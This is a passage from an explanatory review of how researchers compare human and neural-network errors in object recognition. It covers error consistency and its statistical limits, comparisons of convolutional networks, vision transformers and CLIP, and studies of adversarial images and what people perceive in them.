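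| Images | People's accuracy | Networks' accuracy | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 78% | 18% | 0.12 |
| Line drawings | 87% | 23% | 0.08 |
| Silhouettes | 75% | 45% | 0.42 |

ResNet-50's score of 0.068 was more than half the limit set by its accuracy, though far below the 0.331 for two people. People were right on roughly 90% of the cue-conflict images that ResNet-50 got right, against 78% of all the images. Pairs of people had similar accuracies, so their limit was much higher. The limit was also highest for the silhouettes, where people and networks appeared most alike. Before NeurIPS published *Beyond accuracy* in 2020, a reviewer raised this objection and asked for a comparison at similar accuracies.

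The same problem affects a result that seems to favour training on shape. A standard network had a kappa of 0.068 with people, while a network trained on repainted pictures to prefer shape had 0.195. Only shape answers counted as right, so the second network was bound to be more accurate, and that alone raised the limit on its kappa. Its errors may well have been more human-like too.

Klein and colleagues consider two equally accurate observers, one of whom copies the other's result on some share of the images and is right or wrong at random on the rest. They prove that kappa then equals the share copied. In the example at 80% accuracy, copying a quarter of the results gives an agreement of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.68, or 76%, and a kappa of 0.25.

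A quarter of the photographs might be so clear that any observer would classify them correctly, or so blurred that any observer would fail. Kappa alone can't show whether this is so, but researchers can check using the CIFAR-10H data, which record many people's answers for each image.

When two observers differ in accuracy, kappa equals the copied share multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference. Klein and colleagues show that this factor equals 1 if the observer being copied is right on exactly half of the images. They therefore recommend using images that people get right about half the time for comparing people with networks of differing accuracy.

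### How much of the gap is noise

A kappa based on a few hundred images is also imprecise, and researchers had usually reported it without a margin of error. Klein and colleagues estimate one by bootstrapping: they randomly draw as many images as the test set contains, allowing duplicates, recalculate kappa, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. In their simulations, the interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 images, which is about as large as the difference between people and machines that researchers were trying to measure. The experiments with line drawings and silhouettes had only 160 images each.

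They then reanalysed a larger benchmark that Geirhos and others published in 2021, which compared 52 models with people on 17 kinds of altered image. Averaging over these conditions makes the final scores steadier than the scores for any single condition. People were still clearly more consistent with one another than any model was with them. But every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking, which means that many of the reported differences between models could be due to chance.

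Still, on average, about 94% of pairs of models kept their original order in the resampled rankings (the rank correlation, Kendall's tau, averaged 0.88). Klein and colleagues had to estimate the intervals for Brain-Score's ranking by error consistency, because the models' individual answers were not available. They found that any of the models ranked second to tenth could have been the second best.

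For future experiments, they advise collecting at least 1,000 answers from each observer and aiming for an accuracy of about 75%, and no higher than 90%. An accuracy of 50% would be ideal, but people lose motivation when they fail too often. The upper limit matters because kappa is zero if one observer makes no errors, whatever the other does, and near-perfect accuracy causes a similar problem.

Bootstrapping shows that the gap between people and machines is not a fluke of which images happened to be in the test. It does not remove the part of the gap that comes from unequal accuracy. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, get closer to that by sorting the benchmark's images by how difficult people find them. For each kind and strength of distortion, they calculate

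Δ = (mean score on distorted images − mean score on undistorted images) / spread of scores on undistorted images

The scores are people's accuracies after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The conditions fell into four groups: close to undistorted, moderately difficult, very difficult, and so difficult that people were guessing. Agreement between people dropped sharply in the last group, so we can learn little from a network's disagreement with people there. Earlier studies had often averaged over all strengths of a distortion, or compared strengths that only looked similar.

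On the moderately difficult images, people were still more consistent with one another than with networks in which pictures they got wrong. But when a person and a network both got a picture wrong, several of the networks gave the same wrong label as the person nearly as often, after allowing for chance, as another person would. This is probably the best evidence here for human-like mistakes, and error consistency could not have detected it. However, sorting images by human difficulty does not equalise accuracy, so the limit on kappa still applies wherever a network does much better or worse than people.

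### Comparing the evidence behind each decision

Marking answers as right or wrong also discards how close each decision was. In signal detection theory, a standard account of simple perceptual choices, an observer first arrives at a decision variable, such as how much more a picture looks like a dog than a snake, and then answers "dog" if that variable exceeds a threshold called the criterion. Two observers could rank every picture in the same order from most snake-like to most dog-like and still get different pictures wrong, because one needs more evidence before saying "dog".

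Qian and colleagues therefore correlate the decision variables themselves. In the later paper *A signal detection framework for interpreting behavioral similarity*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2026) find that kappa rises with this correlation but also depends on how well each observer separates the classes, where each sets the criterion, and how common each class is.

The 2025 study estimated decision variables from internal activity. For each pair of categories, the researchers found the direction in a network's activity that best separated the two, and recorded each image's position along that direction. They did the same with recordings from about 100 neurons in each of two macaques that had viewed 3,200 computer-generated scenes in eight categories. They corrected for noise in the recordings by splitting the neurons into halves.

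The correlation between the two monkeys was 0.57. The average correlation between the monkeys and 43 networks trained on ImageNet was 0.29, and networks more accurate on ImageNet tended to be less like the monkeys. So a gap between brains and networks remains on a measure that does not depend on accuracy in the way kappa does. The raw pixels alone had correlations of 0.15 and 0.20 with the two monkeys, which suggests that simple differences in the pictures account for part of the 0.29. Two monkeys are a small sample, and they may not represent people well.

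The other half of the 2020 finding held up less well. When compared by decision variables, two networks were on average about as similar as the two monkeys, rather than far more similar. Qian and colleagues traced the discrepancy partly to the step that turned 1,000 labels into 16. Averaging the class probabilities made the networks strongly prefer certain categories on the line drawings, and this shared preference led to shared errors.

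For example, a network might give 90% to one breed of dog and a total of 3% to a category with only three classes. Averaging over each category's classes gives 0.8% for "dog", which has 118 breeds, and 1% for the small category, so the small category is chosen. Averaging corrects for the large number of dog classes, and Geirhos and colleagues describe it as optimal, but it can pick the wrong category when a network's probabilities are unreliable, as they may well be on drawings.

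Qian and colleagues replaced this step with a simple classifier trained on the networks' final features. The networks became more accurate and less biased, and kappa between them dropped considerably. But the new classifier had learned from other line drawings, so it measured how well drawings could be classified from the networks' features rather than the networks' own answers.

### Different concepts or different eyesight

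In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that researchers comparing people with machines tend to overlook the distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does in particular circumstances. Babies, for example, stare longer at an object that seems to float in mid-air than at one that rests on a surface, so they know something about gravity. They still drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands.

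Applied to error consistency, the objection is that a network might have the right concept of a snake and still fail on different photographs than people do. People see sharply only at the centre of their gaze, while a network can receive every part of an image equally sharply, so fine detail that helps or misleads a network may never reach a person's brain. One of the NeurIPS reviewers made a similar point about colour, that people and networks might share a high-level strategy but have trouble with different images because they register colour differently at the start.

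Firestone suggests three remedies: give machines human limitations, give people the machines' limitations, or adapt the task to each. Adapting the task changed the interpretation of an experiment in which people and networks identified objects from small patches of pictures. People's accuracy fell abruptly once the patches shrank below a certain size, while networks' accuracy declined gradually. The experimenters had chosen the patches by testing people. When other researchers chose patches by testing networks, the networks' accuracy fell abruptly too. The contrast between a sudden and a gradual decline, which had looked like a basic difference in how people and networks recognise things, had therefore come from the choice of patches, although the two did rely on different parts of the picture.

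The experiments behind *Beyond accuracy* met some of these conditions. People saw each image only briefly, which left little time for reasoning, and people and networks chose from the same 16 categories. But the networks lacked human eyesight, and they had never trained on line drawings or silhouettes, which people see all their lives. Another reviewer considered the comparison very unfair for that reason.

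Right-or-wrong scoring can also exaggerate a small difference. Firestone discusses a picture of a teapot with the surface of a golf ball, which people call a teapot and many networks call a golf ball. Most people would presumably also rank "golf ball" high among the possible answers, but error consistency records only that one side was right and the other wrong.

Retraining a network can change its answers without showing that a performance limit caused the original errors. Firestone cites networks that learned to rely more on shape by training on repainted pictures, but those networks have different weights, and the original still classifies the cat as an elephant. To find out whether a particular model has learned what a cat is, blurring its input or changing how it reports an answer is a fairer test than retraining it.

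The human scores may be the best reason for caution in interpreting error consistency. All ten people in the cue-conflict experiment presumably knew what a cat is and had roughly similar eyes, yet their kappa with one another was only 0.331. CORnet-S and ResNet-50 reached 0.711 with each other, though both were usually wrong. So people who share a concept can still fail on different images, and two networks failing on the same images doesn't show that either has learned the concept. Error consistency seems to depend mainly on how similar two observers' processing and experience are. A low score between a network and a person is evidence against human-like vision, but much weaker evidence that the network hasn't learned the intended concept. Firestone similarly argues that a small child would almost certainly do badly on Brain-Score's behavioural tests despite having a human brain.

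Some differences seem to remain even when the comparison is fair. Firestone's main example is judging whether two abstract shapes are the same. Nine convolutional networks performed at or near chance on this task even after training, although they easily learned to tell whether two shapes touched or one enclosed the other. Blurred vision cannot explain the failure, since people have it too and find the task trivial. The answer options cannot explain it either, since people and networks chose between the same two. The researchers who ran the test suggested that networks which pass information only forward, from input to output, are fundamentally unable to learn such relations efficiently. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) reports that visual reasoning tasks might not require feedback connections, so that claim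 may have been too strong.

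## Convolutional networks, transformers and image-text models compared

*Beyond accuracy* compared people only with convolutional networks. Vision transformers, which combine information from the whole picture, and image-text models such as CLIP, which learn from captions, might make mistakes more like people's.

### Which categories go wrong, and what they turn into

In *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021) compared one ResNet with four vision transformers, all trained on the full ImageNet collection and the smaller competition set. They tested the models on the cue-conflict images, such as the cat with elephant skin, for which only the shape counts as correct.

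Besides error consistency, the team measured distances between people's and networks' confusion matrices. They turned each observer's errors into a list of shares that add up to one, p for one observer and q for the other, and took the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(p, q) = √[ (D(p‖m) + D(q‖m)) / 2 ]

Here m is the average of p and q, and D(p‖m) = Σ p_i log(p_i / m_i) measures how far p is from that average. With base-2 logarithms, both the distance and the divergence range from 0 to 1.

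The class-wise version of the distance uses 16 shares, one for each true category, and ignores which wrong label the observer chose. The inter-class version uses 240 shares, one for each pairing of a true category with a wrong label. If a person and a network each misclassify five bears and five cats, their class-wise distance is 0. If the person called all ten animals dogs and the network called them all chairs, their inter-class distance is 1.

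The transformers were closer to people than the ResNet was on error consistency and class-wise distance, meaning they failed on more of the same images and categories as people did. The ResNet was closer on inter-class distance, meaning its particular confusions were more human-like, but the paper's abstract leaves this out. The inter-class result is more relevant to whether a model makes plausible mistakes.

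Both results are uncertain. The transformers chose the shape more often, so their accuracy on these images was closer to people's, which alone raises the maximum possible error consistency. The inter-class result may depend on how the team reduced 1,000 labels to 16. They summed the probabilities of all the classes in each category, which favors "dog" because ImageNet has so many breeds.

Tuli and colleagues also retrained the ResNet and one transformer on rotated, blurred, recoloured and otherwise altered photographs. Both came to rely more on shape. Yet the ResNet's errors became less like people's, and the transformer's didn't change significantly, so a preference for shape evidently doesn't guarantee human-like errors.

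### Fifty-two models and seventeen distortions

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) presents the benchmark that Klein and colleagues later reanalysed, which covers far more models. Its 52 models include 24 ordinary convolutional networks, five vision transformers, CLIP, and several networks with much larger training sets. For the human data, 90 people gave 85,120 answers to pictures altered in 17 ways, including blur, noise, low contrast and rotation. They saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern, and chose among 16 categories.

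| Model | Training images | Accuracy on altered pictures | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50 (SWSL) | 940 million | 67.7% | 0.211 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-L) | 1 million | 70.6% | 0.222 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-L) | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| Noisy Student (convolutional) | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |
| CLIP (with a vision transformer) | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |

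Larger training sets clearly improved accuracy, and the best models beat people on most of the distortions. Models with more training data also made noticeably more human-like errors on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred pictures, where people were still more accurate. On the other twelve kinds of picture, more accurate models did not make more human-like errors. Averaged over all 17 kinds, training on 940 million images made ResNet-50's errors barely more human-like, and the transformer's errors became slightly less human-like with more data.

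Unequal accuracy limits error consistency, and this limit alone would produce much of this pattern. Improving a network brings its accuracy closer to people's while they are ahead, but widens the gap once the network is ahead. For example, a network that is right on 90% of pictures can score at most 0.41 against a person who is right on 70%. Klein and colleagues warn that a network can seem less human-like for this reason alone. Noisy Student, the most accurate of the 52 models, scored about the same as AlexNet (0.165), probably in part because of its high accuracy.

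Small differences in the ranking are also unreliable. A second ResNet-50 in the benchmark, with the same kind of training on the same photographs, scored 0.178, compared with 0.208 for the first. That gap is wider than the one between the first ResNet-50 and either transformer in the table.

CLIP's lead is larger, and Geirhos and colleagues looked for the cause. The number of training images didn't seem to explain it, since Noisy Student had nearly as many. Better labels didn't explain it either, because training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet relabelled by CLIP brought its errors hardly any closer to people's. Caption training alone wasn't enough, since a CLIP model built on ResNet-50 did surprisingly badly on the altered pictures. The researchers concluded that the lead comes from caption training and the transformer design in combination.

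CLIP may also have seen distorted images during training. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that image collections from the web already contain blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. They designed six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and tested 58 vision models and 19 people. The best models matched or beat the best people even on these distortions, so familiarity with common distortions can't fully explain the accuracy of recent models. It could still have helped CLIP on the older benchmark.

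### Sorting the pictures by human difficulty

In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu and colleagues re-sorted the benchmark's data by a difficulty score, Δ. This score is the drop in people's transformed accuracy divided by the usual spread of that accuracy on undistorted pictures.

The transformation is ln(a / (1 − a)), where a is accuracy. On undistorted pictures it averaged 2.14 (about 89% correct), with a spread of 0.28. If people get 75% right on a distorted set, the transformed value is 1.10 and Δ is about −3.7. If they get 50% right, Δ is about −7.6. At certain strengths, blur and the opposite filter, which keeps only fine detail, can have the same Δ, although the resulting images look nothing alike.

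The researchers then fitted overlapping bell curves to the scores of all the conditions, a condition being one distortion at one strength. Four curves gave the best balance between fit and simplicity, and these became the four regimes:

| Regime | How people do | Which models' errors are most like people's |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | About as well as on undistorted pictures | Not ranked |
| Near | Moderately worse | Image-text models and convolutional networks, ahead of transformers |
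| Far | Much worse, by varying amounts | Image-text models and transformers, ahead of convolutional networks |
| Extreme | No better than guessing | Excluded |

The extreme regime consists of the 11 distorted conditions, out of 65, in which people were guessing. The far regime is the least well defined because few conditions fall in it.

Sorting the pictures by difficulty made sense, because people's wrong answers were more alike across different distortions of similar difficulty than across different strengths of one distortion. When the distortion was mild, people tended to fail on the same pictures and often chose the same wrong label, presumably because the picture suggested it. Their errors differed more from person to person as the distortion became severe.

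Xu and colleagues compared 31 models on 14 of the 17 distortions: 13 convolutional networks, nine models that they classed as vision transformers, and nine image-text models. For each model and condition they calculated

ρ = a_model / a_human

where a_model is the average of the model's error consistency and misclassification agreement with people, and a_human is the same average between people. They took one representative condition per distortion in each regime and averaged the ratios. A ratio of 1 would mean that a model's errors are as close to people's as people's are to one another's.

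Image-text models ranked high on both the near and the far pictures. Convolutional networks were closer to people than transformers were on the near pictures but less close on the far ones, and both differences were significant at the 1% level. The paper's abstract and statistical tests agree on this order, but its introduction reverses it. On mildly distorted pictures, transformers had higher error consistency with people than convolutional networks did only for blur. Under severe blur or noise, the convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero.

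Xu and colleagues suggest that texture and shape usually indicate the same answer when distortion is mild, so a network that relies on texture can still misclassify the same images that people do. Severe distortion destroys fine detail, which gives an advantage to a network that depends less on it.

Differences in accuracy may explain part of the reversal. On mild distortions, where many models are more accurate than people, transformers often matched or beat the other networks' accuracy, which lowered the highest error consistency they could reach with people. On severe distortions, the convolutional networks' accuracy may have fallen too far below people's for high error consistency. Accuracy can't explain all of the reversal, because convolutional networks also had low misclassification agreement on the far pictures. This measure considers only pictures that both the network and people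 got wrong, and the convolutional networks rarely gave the same wrong label as people.

No model came close to a ratio of 1 in the overall ranking. The transformer group also included a convolutional network, EfficientNet, which had trained on more data than most of the others.

### Architecture or training

Xu and colleagues leave open whether the model families differ because of their design or their training. Comparing models that differ in only one respect gives the fairest evidence, but there is little of it.

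Geirhos and colleagues made one such comparison between networks. ResNet-50 and VGG-16 have different designs but trained on the same photographs, and their error consistency averaged 0.66 over five kinds of altered picture. Two ResNet-50s, one trained on ordinary photographs and one on the repainted pictures that make texture useless, averaged only 0.31. Changing the pictures changed the errors more than changing the design did. The researchers suspect that any sufficiently flexible network finds the same shortcuts in the same data. In line with that, ResNet-50 had an average consistency of 0.53 with a small transformer but 0.28 with BagNet-9, which can use only tiny patches. (BagNet-9 is also much less accurate, which lowers the limit.)

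The training method can affect a model's errors even when the architecture and training photographs stay the same. Five of the benchmark's models were ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, four of them on images altered to fool them. As the alterations grew stronger, the models' errors became more human-like, with error consistency rising steadily from 0.178 to 0.240. Accuracy on the distorted test images fell from 54.5% to 50.1%, so better recognition can't explain the rise in consistency.

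Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, matched their models more carefully. They took a modern convolutional network, ConvNeXt, and a vision transformer of about the same size, each in a version trained on labels and a version trained on captions. Within each kind of training, the two designs had nearly the same ImageNet accuracy. They then used photographs that people had annotated with 16 possible sources of difficulty, such as an unusual pose or poor light, and calculated

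error ratio = (1 − accuracy with that difficulty) / (1 − overall accuracy)

Convolutional networks and transformers had similar ratios for most of the difficulties, whereas the caption-trained models had lower ratios than the label-trained ones. Training therefore seems to affect the mix of mistakes more than design does. But the caption-trained models' ratios were lower partly because a higher overall error rate limits how high the ratio can go. The label-trained transformer was wrong on 14.5% of ImageNet, so its ratio could be at most 6.9, while the caption-trained one was wrong on 33%, which limited its ratio to 3.0. The two kinds of training also used different images, and the study didn't compare any of the mistakes with people's.

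*Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) likewise found that a model's accuracy on fragmented objects correlated strongly with the size of its training set (0.81), and that architecture mattered less. For human-like errors, as opposed to accuracy, a statistical analysis of the 52 benchmark models found that large training sets and transformers both had an effect, with stronger evidence for large training sets.

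A model's design still has some effect on its errors after training on captions. Among the image-text models that Xu and colleagues tested, those with a convolutional image network were closer to people on near pictures than on far ones, as ordinary convolutional networks were.

*Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) reports that confusions were significantly more asymmetric in all six families of network it examined, including transformers and CLIP, than in people. A confusion is asymmetric if, for example, a network often calls cats dogs but seldom calls dogs cats. People's mistakes covered 86% of the possible pairings of a true category with a wrong one, against 31% for the vision transformers. Accuracy alone does not seem to explain this gap. The transformers were somewhat more accurate than people (71% against 62%), and fewer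 errors would cover fewer pairings, but BagNets covered only 55% despite being right only 39% of the time.

### Do better models become less human-like?

Several studies suggest that the most accurate networks are becoming less like human vision. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared 84 networks with maps of the parts of a picture that people consider important for recognising the object. People made these maps in a game by revealing parts of a picture until a partner recognised it. The researchers mapped how strongly each network's answer depended on each pixel, then scored the network's agreement with people as a share of people's agreement with one another.

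DenseNet-121 agreed most with the human maps, scoring 38%. Agreement fell as accuracy rose above DenseNet-121's level. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network at 85.8% on ImageNet, scored 22%, the same as BagNet-33, which is 63% accurate. All the networks scored low. A single average of all the human maps, which mostly marks the centre of the picture, did at least as well as half of them.

The decline doesn't seem inevitable. Fel and colleagues retrained four networks with an added penalty for relying on different parts of the picture than people do. All four became more accurate than the versions trained only to classify, and the parts they relied on were closer to those people use.

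Recordings from monkeys show a similar reversal. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) reported that more accurate networks had become worse at predicting the activity of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) put the turning point at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where the best networks explained roughly half the variation in the neurons' responses. EVA-02, which outperformed people on ImageNet, predicted those responses no better than a small network from 2019.

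A network could use different parts of a picture than people do and still confuse the same things, so these findings don't show that networks' wrong answers have become less human-like. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) compared the errors of 45 models with those of ten people on 80 silhouettes. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the people. Despite the paper's title, error consistency with people rose with accuracy, though only weakly (a rank correlation of 0.38). A model's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether it fails on the same images as people.

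Four of the 34 models that beat people on accuracy also matched the error consistency between people, which no model in the ranking by Xu and colleagues approached. All four were general-purpose commercial models that take images and answer in words, led by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Xu and colleagues tested no models of this kind, and the conditions they list don't include silhouettes. The match is imprecise because the test used only 80 pictures. The other 30 models reached a median of 78% of the human level of error consistency. Training on captions didn't guarantee human-like errors either. CLIP came close to the human level, but SigLIP, another image-text model, shared little of people's error pattern despite being more accurate than they were.

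### What a ranking says about concepts

A model that places high in these rankings tends to misclassify the same pictures as people do. This is some evidence against a crude shortcut, since a network that relies on grass should often fail on pictures that people find easy. It is weaker evidence that the model has learned the intended concept, and the 16 categories are too broad to test whether it can, for example, tell a wolf from a husky.

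A low ranking on error consistency is even harder to interpret. A transformer that recognises cats in images too noisy for people will have lower error consistency with them, even though recognising cats in unfamiliar conditions is part of what its designers wanted.

The ResNet-50 trained on the most strongly altered images tied for fourth place among the 52 models in error consistency with people. Yet Geirhos and colleagues report that turning pictures on their side led to a 50% drop in accuracy for networks trained this way. In tests by Xu and colleagues, people's accuracy showed no significant drop at the 1% level under the same rotation. A network that often fails to recognize a cat turned on its side has only partly learned the concept, even if its other errors resemble people's.

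## Adversarial images and the edges of a learned concept

A colour image 224 pixels on a side consists of 150,528 numbers, and a classifier returns a label for any values of those numbers. Photographs are a tiny share of the possible images, and nearly all the rest look like television static. A network's concept of "snake" is the whole set of images it would label "snake", but a confusion matrix covers only the photographs it was tested on. Two networks could therefore make the same plausible mistakes across all the photographs in ImageNet and still label almost all other images differently.

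A network with a perfect test score can still misclassify some inputs. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, in a high-dimensional space. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 10 million others. But the boundary it learned between the spheres was in the wrong place along most of its axes, so there were points it would misclassify, even though none of them turned up in the random test set.

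An adversarial image is one that someone has altered or chosen so that a model misclassifies it but people do not. It may be a photograph with changes too slight to matter to people, an abstract pattern that a network confidently labels as an object, or an unaltered photograph that networks misclassify.

The wrong label given to an altered photograph is weak evidence about what the network learned, because the attacker can often choose that label. Networks have labelled a slightly altered bear "truck" and a slightly altered elephant "clock". An attacker could probably also have made a network label a snake "dog", which would have looked like a sensible mistake. The size of the change needed to cause the error, and whether people can see any resemblance to the wrong label, are more informative.

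### Photographs that networks fail on

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, found failures on unaltered photographs. To build ImageNet-A, they collected photographs from public websites and kept those that two versions of ResNet-50 got badly wrong. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 (about one in nine) passed this filter, although some of these were presumably unclear or mislabelled. The researchers then limited how often any one misclassification could appear, which left 1,452, and picked out 80 clear pictures by hand.

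"Natural Adversarial Examples" estimates that people classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. Ordinary networks usually do at least that well on standard ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes, but a newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17% on ImageNet-A. Networks that weren't used to select the images also did badly, including a vision transformer that scored 28.2%. These scores date from about 2021.

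The wrong labels that networks give to ImageNet-A images can't show how plausible their typical mistakes are, because Hendrycks and colleagues chose the dataset's 200 classes so that any confusion between them would be glaring, such as calling a Persian cat a candle. They left out similar pairs like Norwich and Norfolk terriers.

Individual mistakes can still reveal which cue a network used, as the leopard-print sofa did. In one picture, a network confidently labelled a dragonfly "banana", and changing the colours was enough to bring back the right answer. The researchers concluded from their dragonfly pictures that networks may rely too heavily on colour and texture.

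Classifiers labelled different pictures of a swimming alligator "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". By LCA distance, calling an alligator a lynx is no worse than calling a snake a dog, since both pairs meet at "vertebrate". The answer "cliff" makes it much harder to believe that the network had at least recognised an animal, as "lynx" alone might suggest.

### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested the common assumption that nobody would see a resemblance between an adversarial image and the label a network gives it. They told participants that a machine had labelled some pictures, sometimes surprisingly, and asked them to guess the labels.

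The first of their eight experiments used 48 abstract patterns that AlexNet had classified as familiar objects. Each pattern appeared with AlexNet's label and one taken at random from the other 47. Participants picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and 98% of them did better than chance. In another experiment, the alternative was AlexNet's second choice, for example "pretzel" instead of "bagel" for a round golden blob. Most participants still tended to pick the first choice. The results held up when the researchers offered all 48 labels at once and asked "What is this?" without mentioning a machine.

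Zhou and Firestone suggest that the classifier's answers seem strange partly because of the task. People distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be it, as when a cloud looks like a dog but nobody takes it for one. A standard classifier's output can't mark a label as a mere resemblance. On this account, "bagel" is a reasonable answer for the golden blob, and a person forced to choose a label might well give it too.

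Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found much weaker agreement. Zhou and Firestone had mostly reported how many participants beat chance, which doesn't show by how much. With 48 patterns and 48 labels, a person who guesses will match the machine once on average, so two matches were enough to count as agreeing. By that standard 88% of participants agreed with the machine when guessing its answers. But Dujmović and colleagues calculate that the same method would report 45% agreement for people wearing blindfolds. Average agreement gives a better idea of its strength:

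| What participants chose between | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's label and a random label, for abstract patterns | 74.2% | 50% |
| Machine's first and second choices | 61.6% | 50% |
| All 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Eight static-like images, to match a given label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Nine digits, for altered handwritten digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Two labels, for photographs with a small altered patch | 73.5% | 50% |
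| Two labels, for 3D objects with altered surfaces | 59.6% | 50% |

Agreement was above chance in every row, so the original finding holds in a weaker form. But it varied widely between patterns. When people could choose from all 48 labels, agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 patterns, and much of the remaining agreement came from a few easy ones, such as the pattern AlexNet labelled "chainlink fence", which looks like a chainlink fence.

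In one of their new experiments, Dujmović and colleagues took ten of the patterns and offered participants the network's label alongside three alternative labels that shared an obvious visual feature with the picture. For a glowing orange curve that a network had labelled "volcano", the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Participants agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random. The network had been over 99% confident when choosing from all 1,000 labels.

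The researchers picked these alternatives by eye to make the choice hard, so low agreement is unsurprising. The experiment is still useful because it removes the orange curve as a clue and tests whether anything else in the picture points people towards "volcano", and almost nothing did. People and networks seem to respond to some of the same surface features, but for people those features only narrow the answer to a group of things that look alike.

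People agreed with the networks no more often on images that fool many networks. Dujmović and colleagues found 20 patterns that at least nine of ten networks classified the same way. When the alternative labels shared visible features with the pattern, people chose the networks' label slightly less often than chance. The researchers also made a set of images that look like static. On these, people agreed with the networks at chance overall, and not reliably above chance for any single image.

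Eyesight could again explain some of the difference, since Zhou and Firestone point out that many adversarial changes are too fine for people to see or even for a computer screen to display. Dujmović and colleagues answer that the same method produced some patterns that people could decipher and others that they could not, and that there is no reason to think the second kind depended on finer detail. The golden blob and the orange curve, at least, are both easy to see.

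### Small changes that shift human choices

Slight changes to an image can influence people too. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed participants two copies of one photograph, one altered to push networks towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants had unlimited time to choose the more cat-like copy, and the photograph could show something unrelated, such as an omelette.

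When no colour value changed by more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255, people chose the networks' favoured copy 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A network not used to make the images chose that copy 85.3% of the time. Larger changes influenced people more, although people still made few errors when asked what the photograph showed. They also tended to switch copies when the question changed from "cat" to "truck", so they weren't just picking the less distorted one.

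Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. An experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, described in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, suggests that such patterns carry real information. They trained a network only on adversarial images with the wrong labels, as if every bird had been altered and labelled "bicycle", and every bicycle altered and labelled "bird". The network still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, so it must have learned from the faint patterns the alterations had added.

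These patterns are shortcuts. People apparently detect them slightly but give them almost no weight when they can see an elephant. That difference in weight is enough to make the model's concept different from the human one, even if people are at least slightly sensitive to every cue the model uses.

### How much a network counts as a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure everything that a network counts as a cat. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all images that it assigns to the class with more than 90% confidence:

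PM = {x : p(c | x) > 0.9}

Here x is any image, photograph or not, and p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to class c. The researchers drew samples from this set by starting with random static and adjusting it until the network was confident enough. They then estimated in how many independent directions the samples varied:

d = (Σ_j λ_j)² / Σ_j λ_j²

Each λ_j is the variance of the samples along one direction. If the variances in three directions are 4, 4 and 0, then d is 64/32, or 2. For comparison, the researchers calculated the same number for real photographs of each class:

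| Network | Numbers in each image | Dimension of photographs of a class | Dimension of the network's set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 classifier | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 |
| CLIP | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 |

The gap is larger than it looks because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. If each direction allowed only two distinguishable values, 10 dimensions would hold 1,024 images, while 3,060 dimensions would hold a 922-digit number of images. Salvatore and colleagues therefore use the term "exponential misalignment."

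The gap may also explain adversarial images. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every possible picture, so a small change is enough to move a photograph of a dog into the "cat" set. In a simplified model with smooth, rounded sets, the average squared distance from a random image to the set fell from about 500 to about 50 as the set's dimension rose to the maximum. On the same scale, two random images are about 512 apart.

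If this is right, networks that resist small alterations should have smaller sets. Salvatore and colleagues found this pattern across 18 networks, though a correlation can't establish that set size is the cause. Even the most robust networks had sets of about 250 dimensions, about 25 times the figure for photographs. Nearly all the samples looked like static, but a few from the most robust networks and the lowest-dimensional sets resembled a horse, a dog or a deer.

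The comparison with people is less secure. Salvatore and colleagues measured how much photographs of cats vary, not which images people would call a cat. People also recognise cats in drawings and in photographs with a little noise added to every pixel. Because that noise varies in every direction, the human set must have more than 10 dimensions by this measure, and the true gap is smaller than the table suggests. The static is better evidence of a gap, since the network was over 90% confident that it showed a cat and no person would agree.

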